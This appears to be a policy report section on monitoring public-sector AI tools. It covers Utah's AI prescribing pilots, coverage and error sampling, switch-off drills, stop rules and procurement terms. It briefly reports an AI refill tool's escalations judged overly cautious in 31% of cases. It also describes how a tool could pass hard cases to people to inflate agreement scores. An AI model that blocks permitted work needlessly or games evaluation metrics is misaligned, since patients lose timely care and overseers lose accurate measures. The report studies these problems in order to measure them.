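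Public bodies often rely on a human reviewer to catch such errors, but people who see a tool get nearly everything right may start approving its work by habit. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is wrong in 5% of cases and a careful reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so errors get through in 1% of cases. If a better model is wrong in only 2% of cases but the reviewer relaxes and catches 40% of the errors, the share rises to 1.2%. The National Audit Office mentions overreliance on automated systems only briefly, as a risk for workforce planners.

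In the lung nodule study, clinicians changed their minds in nearly 8% of cases, which could mean that the tool helped them correct mistakes or that they deferred to it too readily. Only following up the patients would show which.

AI can also overload a service from outside. The National Audit Office expects a surge in applications, and part of it is legitimate because AI makes applying easier. If an office can process 1,000 applications a week and receives 1,200, its backlog grows by 200 a week, and after ten weeks a new applicant waits an extra two weeks. Making the form harder would cut the numbers, but it could also exclude people who were always entitled to help and could not manage the form before. CoWIN's automated requests came from people competing for a fixed number of appointments, so they offer little guidance on handling 200 extra applications that may all be genuine.

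### The case for speed

Agarwal and colleagues argue in a Tony Blair Institute paper that caution about AI can also harm people. Doctors give chemotherapy, although it is toxic, because untreated cancer is worse. The paper argues that regulators often fail to make the same comparison for AI. They demand more proof from a new tool than from the practice it would replace, so waiting seems harmless. They may also apply similar scrutiny to low-risk tools and to autonomous triage, which delays the safer tools and leaves less time to check the dangerous ones.

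Delay would do the most harm where care is scarce. Kenya has 240 radiologists for more than 56 million people. At the average rate in OECD countries, most of them rich, it would have more than 5,000. For many Kenyans, the alternative to an AI reading of a scan may be no reading at all. In San Diego, according to the paper, a system that monitored patients for sepsis cut deaths in hospital by 17%. If health services hold back, patients will also take their questions to consumer chatbots, where nobody in the health service can check the answers.

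Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. The paper reports that 8 million people a year die in low- and middle-income countries from conditions that timely, good care could treat, but this figure measures the need for care, not how many of those people AI could save. The claim that a mental health chatbot has supported 14 million users comes from the company's own website. The basic point is still right, because if the tool works, an extra year of testing means more people die.

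Whether to wait for a trial before launching a tool depends partly on how quickly somebody would notice if it were harmful. Suppose a tool has an 80% chance of saving 100 lives a month and a 20% chance of causing 100 deaths a month. Waiting for a perfectly accurate six-month trial would mean an average of 0.8 × 100 × 6 = 480 lives not saved. Launching at once avoids that loss, but a harmful tool would run until somebody stopped it. If that took *T* months, the average loss would be 0.2 × 100 × *T* = 20*T* lives.

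| Months before a harmful tool is stopped | Average lives lost by launching at once | Average lives lost by a six-month trial |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 120 | 480 |
| 24 | 480 | 480 |
| 36 | 720 | 480 |

With these numbers, launching at once is better if the health service can spot and stop a harmful tool within two years. Kenya's authority was still using its original premium model 13 months after IDinsight warned about it. A phased launch like Jharkhand's can reduce both losses, because the first areas provide evidence while the rest wait.

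Critics mostly question the evidence for AI. BMJ Group contrasts AI with new medicines, which normally need regulatory approval, an assessment of their value and randomised trials before widespread use. Mary Dixon-Woods, who directs a research institute at Cambridge, said the evidence was "not yet clear" on whether software that writes clinical notes saves clinicians time (THIS Institute's *Response to the publication of Fit for the Future*). The National Audit Office says that saving a few minutes on many tasks rarely frees up a useful block of time. Shah asks why AI should turn out differently after so many failed NHS digital projects.

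Others distrust the institute itself. Keep Our NHS Public (2024), a campaign group, complained about Tony Blair's informal influence on the government. Blair had personally championed the National Programme as prime minister. HSJ's *The Blair Institute’s faith in AI is a distraction* argued that an institute report on AI in the NHS neglected practical ways to improve the NHS's data. Blair's record is a reason to check the institute's claims carefully, but it does not show that the argument about delay is wrong.

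The comparison with medicines is a more serious reply. Patients also suffer while they wait for a new drug, but regulators still require trials because some promising drugs turn out to be useless or harmful. The institute's own test compares a tool with current practice, so it also requires somebody to have measured current practice, which the National Programme and many AI Lab projects did not do.

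The two sides disagree more about timing than about safeguards. The institute wants independent oversight and strong monitoring, but would allow more tools into use before the evidence is complete. It also argues that low-risk tools alone cannot close the gap in care, while the National Audit Office advises starting with them. The rules for health care may soon change, because the UK government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

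Experience with the older programmes supports moving quickly when a decision is easy to reverse. India built CoWIN quickly and could still drop its online-only rule within weeks, whereas the National Programme's hurried ten-year contracts were hard to change. A public body that wants to launch an AI tool early can sign a short contract and keep a staffed route open, so that it can switch the tool off without stopping the service.

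## What to measure after launch

A public body can switch off a harmful tool early only if it notices the harm early. A small set of measures would help, and most need a baseline from before launch, which the National Programme for IT lacked. Some of these measures are already in use. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, for example, lets companies test AI tools that state rules would otherwise block, including several that prescribe medicine, and publishes the agreement for each test.

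| Failure mode | Measure | Already in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Access exclusion | People served, as a share of everyone eligible | Yes, for vaccination, as in Jhajjar |
| Classification exclusion | Share of randomly chosen decisions, including refusals, that experts would change | Partly, in Utah |
| Single point of failure | Time the fallback route takes to start, and the share of normal demand it can handle | Proposal for AI services |
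| Function creep | Share of data accesses that match a public list of approved uses | Utah publishes the lists, but comparing them with logs is a proposal |
| Weak feedback loop | Time from first report to fix, and share of errors the agency found itself | Proposal, though Utah sets a deadline for reporting serious incidents |
| Any of the four, after a model changes | Score on a fixed test set at every update | Proposal, though Utah collects companies' test cases before approval |
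| Any of the four, during launch | Difference between areas with the tool and areas still waiting | Yes, for Jharkhand's fingerprint checks |

### Counting everyone who is eligible

Suppose 1,000,000 people are eligible for a service, 800,000 reach it and 760,000 get what they came for. The service's own logs cover only the 800,000, so they give a success rate of 760,000/800,000, or 95%. The true figure is 760,000/1,000,000, or 76%. In general:

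Coverage = share who reach the service × share of those who are served = 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

Breaking the logs down by group does not solve the problem. In the table below, rural and urban users do equally well once they reach the service, so the logs would show no gap between them.

| | Eligible | Reach the service | Served | Success rate in the logs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 600,000 | 540,000 | 513,000 | 95% | 86% |
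| Rural | 400,000 | 260,000 | 247,000 | 95% | 62% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 760,000 | 95% | 76% |

The number of eligible people has to come from outside the service. For a vaccine, a census gives a good estimate. For a benefit that depends on income, usually nobody has a list of the people who qualify, so the estimate has to come from a household survey with enough questions to work out who does.

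A survey can also ask people who never used the service why they did not. Estimating a 76% coverage rate to within three percentage points would take a random sample of about 780 people, whether the eligible population is one million or 100 million. The service would have missed only about 190 of them, so the estimated share giving each reason would be accurate only to within about seven points. The interviews need to be in person, because a survey by app or text message would miss many of the people the service missed.

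Bangla and colleagues name weak monitoring of equity as one of three main gaps in digital health programmes, and recommend routinely reporting results for each group. Utah asks companies in advance which vulnerable groups can use their product and how they expect it to affect access and equity. These questions are on the application form in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*.

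Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions, began its Utah pilot in January 2026. About three months in, the office wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it was checking safety first, and that it planned to study effects on particular groups of patients later. Putting safety first is sensible, but someone still needs to record how long people wait for a renewal now, before many of them switch to the tool.

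### Having experts decide cases again

For classification exclusion, experts can take a random sample of cases, including refusals, and decide them again.

Doctronic's first five months of results show how much refusals matter. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28% to a doctor, who considered 31% of these escalations overly cautious. The table applies those percentages to 1,000 requests.

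| | Doctor agreed with the AI | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87 |

Doctors agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases, and more than half of the disagreements were about cases it had declined to approve. Checking only the approvals would have missed these. The 87 patients in this example would still have seen a doctor, so they would have lost time but not their medicine. In a benefits office where nobody reviews refusals, people wrongly refused would have got nothing.

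TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the office as calling caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a side effect, the doctor would probably not have known about it either. Utah's Medical Licensing Board raised a related objection in April, when it asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board argued that a renewal requires a fresh assessment of the patient, including side effects and interactions with other drugs.

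Doctronic also reported a higher agreement rate of 97%, which counts a recommendation as correct if either of two doctors accepted it. But the second doctor saw only cases where the first had wanted more information, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it.

Better checks would use outside doctors who do not see the AI's answer first, have a second doctor review a random share of all cases, and contact some patients again. The state has started to have a third party validate the data, according to slides for the board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. The slides also report that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This comparison is useful because a tool can't be expected to agree with doctors 99% of the time if they agree with each other only 90% of the time.

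### How many cases to check

Finding no errors in a sample does not show that there are none. If a system gets a share *p* of cases wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest plausible error rate is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call it the rule of three, and drug safety specialists also use it for groups of patients, such as one sex or age band, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and adds that researchers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. The exact formula is better for smaller samples and, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot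 studies* points out, also allows a stricter or looser standard than 5%.

| Cases checked, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate, rule of three | Highest plausible error rate, exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Small groups need extra cases in the sample. If a group makes up 2% of users, a random sample of 500 will include about 10 of them. Even if all 10 decisions were correct, the system could still be getting about a quarter of that group's cases wrong. A random sample would need about 5,000 cases to include 100 from the group.

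Oversampling a small group lets experts review far fewer cases than a simple random sample would need, for example 100 from the group and 400 from everyone else. The overall error rate then has to weight each group by its true share of cases. Suppose the small group makes up 2% of all cases, and experts find 10 errors in its 100 cases and 4 in the other 400. The error rates are 10% and 1%, so the overall rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.2%. Dividing 14 errors by 500 cases would give 2.8%, more than twice as high.

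Utah has already made a similar change. Doctronic could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 renewals in total, which would have averaged little more than one for each of the 191 drugs it handled. The state now requires 250 renewals within each group of medicines before that group can advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

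### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which AI issues new prescriptions, not just renewals. Adults with mild or moderate acne fill in a questionnaire, scan their face with a phone and may get a prescription for a cream or gel within 15 minutes. The tool can choose only from treatments the state has approved in advance. It must stop or pass the case to a person if, for example, the patient is pregnant or has severe acne.

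ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes a pilot with three stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. For up to 500 patients in the next stage, the tool prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, doctors check a 10% sample each month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly samples in the last stage, but the state's own account matches ABC News' report. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious side effects and written approval from the state.

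If each of the first 100 patients gets one prescription, a tool meets the target if doctors disagree with no more than five of them. A tool that doctors would disagree with 8% of the time in the long run would still have an 18% chance of passing. Nolla reported 96% agreement before the launch, and a tool with that long-run rate would fail about one time in five. So the result for 100 patients is only a rough guide to whether a tool is good enough.

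Utah set stricter targets for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. The last column below shows the highest disagreement rate still plausible, by the same 5% standard, if a company only just met its target.

| Pilot and stage | Cases reviewed | Agreement required | Disagreements allowed | Highest plausible disagreement rate |
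|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, first stage | 100 | 95% | 5 | 10% |
| Legion, first stage | 250 | Over 98% | 4 | 3.6% |
| Legion, next stage | 1,000 | Over 99% | 9 | 1.6% |

A looser target makes some sense for acne, since a wrong cream usually does less harm than a wrong psychiatric medicine. The choice of drugs is also more reassuring than the requirement of no serious side effects. If none appear among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be 3%, and if none appear among the first 500, it could still be 0.6%. A serious side effect that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing among the first 100 and a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500.

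The last stage has a different weakness, which is that doctors would check few cases while the service is small. If Nolla issued 300 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would contain 30. If an update then raised the error rate from almost nothing to 3%, there would be a 40% chance that the next month's sample contained no errors. With 100 cases a month, the chance would be about 5%. A fixed number of cases would therefore be safer than a fixed percentage until the service has grown. Doctors will also review every reported side effect, but patients can only report the ones they notice.

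Doctors will learn little about small groups from the first 500 patients. The tool works partly from photographs of faces, so skin tone is an obvious thing to check. If 2% of patients had a particular skin tone, doctors would have seen only about 10 of them before moving to sampling.

The published descriptions of the first stage cover the prescriptions the tool writes but not the patients it declines to treat. Nolla has to report how often the tool stops a case, but that number does not show whether it was right to stop. Doctors could check by deciding 100 of those cases again.

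### Switch-off drills

The simplest way to find out whether a fallback route works is to turn the main system off on purpose. The two things to measure are how long staff take to start serving people by the fallback route and what share of normal demand they can handle.

Suppose a clinic uses an AI phone line to sort 200 patients a day. In a drill, staff need 45 minutes to start answering calls themselves and can then handle 120 patients a day. In a four-day outage, like the one that hit some NHS trusts in 2006, the backlog would reach about 320 patients. If the clinic could handle 220 patients a day once the line was back, clearing the backlog would take another 16 days.

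Short drills can miss the problems of a long outage, such as the one at Birmingham Children's Hospital in 2006. A one-hour drill each quarter and a full-day drill once a year would be a reasonable start. Drills make some patients wait, so the clinic should pick quiet days and turn the system back on if waits reach a limit set in advance.

Utah's pilots have a fallback that nobody seems to have tested at scale. A data breach, critical failure or severe side effect pauses the AI's independent decisions, and doctors go back to reviewing every case. In the earlier example, doctors who had been checking 30 prescriptions a month would have to check 300. A drill would show how long patients would wait.

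A drill should also cover losing the supplier's model. An agency can run its backup model for a day to find out whether it could switch as quickly as the State Department did when it had to give up Claude.

### Comparing access logs with approved uses

To detect function creep, a public body can publish a list of its approved uses and count how many access log entries match the list. It can look into the rest and either stop each use or openly decide to approve it.

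Nolla's contract already contains such a list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bans the company from selling or transferring patients' data and allows it to disclose the data only to:

- cloud and technical providers working on its behalf
- pharmacists, pharmacies and doctors who treat the patient
- the state and auditors it has vetted, without identifying details where outsiders are validating individual records
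- authorities with a legal right to it
- anyone the patient has chosen.

The entry for legal requirements could hide function creep even if every disclosure matched the list. Singapore's police obtained contact-tracing data through this kind of general power. The company would therefore need to publish the number of disclosures under each entry. If the number under "legal requirements" rose from 0 to 40 in a month, people could ask why.

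The National Audit Office notes that UK central government departments must publish details of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions. The register of these tools does not cover the data each one opens, so somebody would still have to do the comparison with logs.

A log records which account opened a file but not the reason. Auditors could choose 500 entries at random and ask the staff involved to explain them. If all 500 had a good explanation, the share of improper access would probably be below 0.6%. For a database with ten million accesses a year, that could still mean up to 60,000 improper ones, so auditors should also look for unusual patterns, such as one health worker's account opening thousands of records.

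### Timing repairs

An agency should measure the time from first report to fix, and include reports that are still open. Suppose it receives ten reports of separate faults. It fixes five, after 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, and the other five are still open after 200 days. The median for the fixed faults is 20 days, but half of all the faults have been open for more than six months. The agency should also count from when anyone first reports the problem, not from when it accepts that the problem exists. Counted from IDinsight's warning, the problem with Kenya's premium model was still unfixed after 13 months.

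Utah requires companies to report the most serious incidents within 24 hours, but this measures only how quickly the state finds out. The state also lists changes to the Doctronic agreement, including the removal of two drugs from the approved list. Adding the date when someone first raised each concern would let anyone calculate how long each fix took.

The other measure is the share of errors that the agency found through its own checks. If it confirmed 80 errors in a year, 20 through audits and 60 through complaints, the share is 25%. But the agency could raise that figure by ignoring complaints, so it also needs an estimate of all errors, including those nobody has found.

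An agency can estimate its total errors by having experts decide a random sample of cases again. Suppose it makes 50,000 decisions a year, and experts find 10 errors in a sample of 500. That 2% error rate implies about 1,000 errors a year, though with a sample this small the true number could be anywhere from roughly 500 to 1,800. If the agency corrected 80 errors that year, it fixed about 8% of them. Publishing that percentage would make it harder to present a low number of complaints as good news.

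### Testing every update

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, warned of "scope creep" in Utah's pilots, where a vendor could significantly change a tool after approval with less scrutiny than it first received. After the first results, Doctronic's co-chief executive said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Even if well meant, such a change would mean that the 91% agreement rate described an older version.

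The remedy is to keep a fixed set of cases with known answers and run it again whenever the model changes. Lighthouse Reports did this once for Kenya and found that a proposed improvement would have put fewer households in the right band. In Utah, companies that use generative AI must, before approval, hand over the test cases from their own attempts to break the product and provide a version that officials can test, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. Those test cases would be a good start for a set that the state keeps and reruns.

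The overall score is not enough, because an update can fix some cases and break others.

| 1,000 test cases | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 920 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 10 |

Here the score rises from 950 to 960. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because with 70 changed answers, a difference that large would appear by chance more than one time in five even if the update made no difference on average. The 30 newly wrong answers deserve more attention. If 20 of them were among the 50 cases in one minority language, the service would have become much worse for its speakers, even though the overall score rose.

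Because a language model's answers vary, agencies should run each test case several times and count it as passed only if every answer is right. Running all the test cases every week, as well as at announced updates, would catch unannounced changes. Agencies also need a contract that keeps the old version available until the new one has passed, so that they can go back if they find a problem.

The agency should keep the answers to its test cases secret, because a supplier that knows them can tune the model to them. It should also add cases based on real mistakes as they occur. To keep scores comparable over time, it can report results for the original and new cases separately.

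### Rolling out in stages

Comparing results before and after a launch can mislead if other things change at the same time. Suppose coverage is 70% in every area before a tool arrives. Six months later it is 76% where the tool is running and 73% in areas still waiting for it. The waiting areas gained three points without the tool, so the tool seems to have added only three of the six points gained where it is running. Comparing areas this way works best if officials choose the order of the rollout at random, as in Jharkhand.

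The number of areas matters more than the number of people, because people in the same place share clinics, staff and phone coverage. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of people surveyed in each area and ρ measures how alike they are. With 500 people in each of 20 areas and a ρ of 0.02, the divisor is about 11, so the 10,000 interviews give about as much information as 900 independent ones. The same number of interviews spread over 100 areas, with 100 people in each, would give as much as about 3,400.

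The stages of Utah's pilot limit harm but provide no such comparison. Patients choose to sign up and all of them get the tool, so the pilot can show how often doctors agree with it, but not whether more people get treated for acne. If more people applied than the first stage could take, the company could choose among them by lottery and compare how many of those chosen and not chosen had received treatment three months later.

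### Cost, gaming and privacy

Expert time is probably the main cost. At 15 minutes per case, deciding 500 cases again takes 125 hours, or a little over three weeks for one full-time reviewer. A second expert for every case doubles that. The sample does not need to grow with the population, so a national service can easily afford it. A small council, however, might spend more on checking a tool than it saves by using it. Councils that use the same tool could share a test set and a group of reviewers, though each would still need to count its own eligible people.

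Companies and agencies will also try to look good on whatever others measure. Suppose a tool handles 1,000 cases, and doctors agree with it on 98% of 900 easy ones but only 60% of 100 hard ones. Overall agreement is 94.2%, just short of a 95% target. If the tool passes all the hard cases to a person, its agreement rate rises to 98% even though the tool is no better. Passing them on may be good for patients, but the higher rate would overstate how much work the tool can do.

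Utah writes its agreements with companies so that they gain nothing by escalating fewer cases, which protects patients from a tool that decides too many cases on its own. A target for how often reviewers agree with the tool can encourage companies to escalate too many cases, so the state should publish escalation rates next to agreement rates. Legion already has to include both accepted and denied renewals in its monthly reports. It also helps if someone outside the company chooses which cases to check, and if the reviewers' pay does not depend on the result.

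Measuring exclusion by group also creates a privacy risk. Calculating an error rate for disabled people or speakers of a minority language requires knowing who they are, and a database of that information could easily be used for other purposes. One solution is to collect the information only in surveys and audits, from a few thousand people instead of everyone. An independent statistics office could keep the answers separate from the service's records and delete them after publishing the totals.

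Small groups are again the hardest case. If only 500 members of a group use a service, an oversample of 100 means asking one in five of them to disclose who they are. Removing names may not protect them, because a village may have only one blind man of a certain age. The office could combine several years of results or publish figures only for larger groups, but a new problem would then take longer to show up.

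An agency can compare neighbourhoods without asking people which group they belong to. This works fairly well for groups that live close together, but not for blind people, who are spread across neighbourhoods. For them, the agency could pay blind volunteers to try the service and report where they got stuck. Volunteers are not a random sample, so their reports would not give an error rate, but they could have shown in an afternoon that CoWIN had no audio CAPTCHA.

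## Who must act on the measurements

Blind volunteers could have found CoWIN's missing audio CAPTCHA in an afternoon, but the site would not have changed until someone with authority over it ordered a fix. The National Programme for IT also changed slowly, although auditors and MPs kept reporting its delays.

Sir David Nicholson was both chief executive of the NHS and Senior Responsible Owner of its National Programme for IT. A Senior Responsible Owner monitors a project's risks and answers for its results. In August 2011, the Committee of Public Accounts worried that Nicholson's "significant other responsibilities" had kept him from fully carrying out this role, and concluded that accountability was poor as a result, according to UK Parliament's *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011).

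The Public Accounts Committee had already reported in 2007, in its *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Seventh Report*, that nearly half of the owners of government IT projects spent less than 20% of their time on the role. More than half had never done the job before, and 21% of those in charge of the riskiest programmes had not met the minister responsible.

In 2011 the committee wanted closer scrutiny of Nicholson but insisted that he stay, for continuity. The UK government partially agreed and kept him. Neither proposed removing any of his other duties. A full-time owner of the programme might still have struggled, because ten-year contracts limited what anyone could change, but would at least have had time to find out why the Department's figures differed from its suppliers'.

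### Roles and powers

A national AI tool needs a named owner who spends most of the week on it, controls its budget and can switch it off. The 2007 committee wanted owners to stay until their project was finished. An AI tool that keeps changing is never finished, so a departing owner should hand over a signed list of open faults. Handovers are risky, and in 2013 another UK parliamentary report warned that the National Programme's benefits had become less certain when responsibility for securing them passed to local trusts.

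AI tools that nobody formally launched also need someone accountable for them. The National Audit Office suggests that audit committees ask who is accountable for AI built into other companies' products, such as an assistant that comes with office software.

The evaluator, who takes the measurements, should not report to the owner. US rules only partly achieve this. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), set the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. The memorandum requires a reviewer who did not help develop the tool, but the reviewer can work for the same agency. Each agency's Chief AI Officer must also both promote AI and oversee compliance with the rules, and these two jobs conflict when a popular tool fails a test. A university or a national statistics office would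 be more independent, but would take longer to get access.

Somebody outside the project must also be able to order a pause. In 2007 the central bodies that oversaw British government IT had no power to halt a failing programme. Public Accounts Committee members noted that ministers had that power, but a minister who has championed a programme has strong reasons not to use it. In 2011 the government set up the Major Projects Authority, which could examine projects and intervene when they went off track, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury minutes February 2013* (2013). The Authority reviewed the National Programme that year, and the government cited the review when explaining why it was breaking up the programme. Others had been pressing for change for years, so the review was not the only cause.

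People the tool has misjudged need a human with the power to change the decision. M-25-21 requires agencies to offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal, but only "when appropriate". The appeal officer should send every successful appeal to the evaluator, because a cluster of similar cases may reveal a fault that a random sample missed.

Publication helps when all these people fail to act. If a public body routinely publishes its measurements, thresholds and pauses, outsiders can get this information without the kind of fight that reporters in Kenya needed the Ombudsman's help to win.

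### How to write a stop rule

A stop rule, set in advance, requires a public body to pause or withdraw a system when a measure reaches a threshold. It should state the measure, the threshold, the deadline, who decides and what service replaces the system.

Suppose a health ministry plans an AI tool to decide who qualifies for free health insurance. Each month 50,000 people apply and 20,000 qualify. Before launch, the ministry finds that its caseworkers wrongly refuse 10% of the people who qualify, which gives it a baseline.

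| Part of the rule | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Exclusion error rate. Each month, experts decide randomly chosen cases again until they have found 200 people who qualify |
| Threshold | The tool wrongly refused 30 or more of the 200 (15%) |
| Deadline | The evaluator reports within 14 days of the end of the month, and any pause starts within two days after that |
| Who decides | The pause is automatic. Only the health minister can override it, in writing and with published reasons |
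| Replacement | Caseworkers decide applications, and everyone still waiting has free cover until they do |
| Restart | A corrected version passes the same test while running in the background, and caseworkers have reconsidered the refusals since the last good result |

Because 40% of applicants qualify, the experts would need to look at about 500 cases to find 200.

The threshold is higher than the baseline because samples vary by chance. A lower threshold would keep pausing a tool no worse than the caseworkers, while a higher one could miss a serious fault. The table shows the chances for three thresholds, calculated with the binomial distribution.

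| Wrong refusals that trigger a pause | Chance each month of pausing a tool with a 10% error rate | Chance of at least one such pause in a year | Chance each month of pausing a tool with a 20% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of 200 | 14% | 85% | Over 99% |
| 30 of 200 | 1.6% | 18% | 97% |
| 35 of 200 | 0.1% | 1% | 83% |

The ministry could reasonably choose 30. It would then have roughly a one-in-six chance of pausing unnecessarily each year, but would almost always catch a doubling of the error rate within a month. A larger sample would make both unnecessary pauses and missed doublings less likely.

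Deadlines matter because harm accumulates. If the error rate doubled to 20%, the tool would wrongly refuse an extra 2,000 people a month. Even if the fault began on the first day of a month, the pause would start about 46 days later, after about 3,000 extra wrong refusals. A 13-month delay like Kenya's would lead to 26,000 of them.

A missed deadline should also trigger the pause. Otherwise an agency could avoid it by never producing results. In 2011 MPs complained that the Department of Health's information was often late and contradicted other evidence. The Department also apologised for failing to tell them about a £200 million advance payment to CSC.

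The replacement service is usually the hardest part to write. If the remaining caseworkers could decide only 30,000 applications a month during a pause, the backlog would grow by 20,000 a month, and without temporary cover the rule would harm the people it should protect. About 12,000 of those 20,000 people would not qualify, but the ministry would still pay for their temporary cover. A ministry that cannot afford this needs more caseworkers before launch.

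This rule covers only people who managed to apply, so access exclusion needs a separate rule that uses coverage as its measure. A rule for function creep could block any use of the data that is not on the approved list until a named official publicly approves it.

### Contract terms that make stopping possible

A stop rule is of little use if stopping costs too much. By 2011 CSC had delivered only 10 of its 166 main care records systems, yet the Department of Health told MPs that ending the contract might cost more than completing it.

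OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) lists terms that US agencies should put in AI contracts, some of which bind agencies much more strictly than others.

The memorandum says agencies must be able to evaluate a tool regularly, and suppliers must provide the access and time for it. The agency's test data should stay hidden from the supplier, and a contract cannot forbid an agency from sharing results internally. The provisions on model changes are much weaker. Agencies "should consider" requiring notice of new AI features, and OMB only encourages them to make suppliers return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly. A stop rule needs both the notice and the return to an earlier version to be mandatory, because the evaluator's last result may not apply to a model that has changed.

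Evaluators also need access to logs, because the company that hosts a rented model may hold the only record of the model's answers and who used it. The contract should let the evaluator read those logs directly, in a usable format, and keep them for as long as people can appeal.

M-25-22 asks agencies, as soon as they decide not to renew a contract, to agree with the supplier how they will get their data back. Contracts must permanently bar suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent. OMB lists minimum spending, fixed contract lengths and exclusive discounts among the practices that tie a customer to one supplier, so a cheap deal with such terms can make a later pause expensive.

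The organisation that runs the service should be able to enforce these terms itself. NHS trusts were due to take over their care records systems from 2015–16, but in 2011 they had no direct contract with the suppliers and did not know what the systems would cost them.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US government, published a draft AI contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026. A revised version in June applies to large language models that handle government data, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the revision drops a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", which would have made function creep easier. The revision also gives suppliers written notice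 and a chance to fix a fault before the government can end a contract for cause. That is fair to suppliers, but a contract should let the agency stop using the tool during that period.

### What current rules require

Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, Britain's central government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool they use in decisions. The government's AI Playbook gives guidance on using AI lawfully, securely and responsibly, and a May 2026 guide from the National Audit Office suggests questions for audit committees.

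In February 2026, India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare published its *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (SAHI), which makes 32 recommendations.

The European Union's AI Act puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits or health services. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

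| Failure mode | UK transparency standard and audit questions | US memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 | India's SAHI | EU AI Act, high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access exclusion | No question about a fallback route | Users can give feedback, but no fallback route | Check high-impact tools for unequal effects, but no fallback route | Accessibility for disabled people |
| Classification exclusion | Question on bias, none on appeals | Testing, monitoring, human review and appeals | Representative data and checks for bias, but no appeals | Human oversight and a right to an explanation |
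| Single point of failure | Question on risks from suppliers | A fail-safe where practicable, and terms against lock-in | Continuity plans for health data | Robustness, which may include backups |
| Function creep | Question on the legal basis for using data, and public records of tools | New assessment if a tool's purpose changes significantly | A clear legal basis for sharing data | Use only as the supplier's instructions allow |
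| Weak feedback loop | Question on how officials will decide to stop a pilot | Monitoring, and a duty to stop uses that break the rules | Monitoring, and criteria for ending pilots | Logs, incident reports and a duty to suspend risky uses |

The biggest gap is that the British questions, the US memoranda and the Indian recommendations do not require a staffed or paper fallback, although the evidence that people suffer without one is stronger than the evidence for most other failures. Utah's pilots can fall back on doctors, but a state agency chose that arrangement, and M-25-21 covers only federal agencies.

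The US rules are the most detailed of those already in force. They would have covered Kenya's premium model, because M-25-21 sets no minimum level of complexity for AI and presumes that tools for health insurance underwriting are high-impact. But the memorandum gives members of the public no rights, so someone wrongly refused by an agency cannot rely on it in court. The Chief AI Officer can also exempt small, short pilots by certifying them, and can waive individual requirements for a tool.

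India's SAHI strategy is voluntary, and its committee describes it as a guiding framework. One of its principles, "Innovation over Restraint", favours responsible innovation over caution when other things are equal. The strategy recommends giving regulators and auditors more AI skills and setting up AI units in health departments. India would need both before it could enforce anything stricter.

### Whether governments follow their own rules

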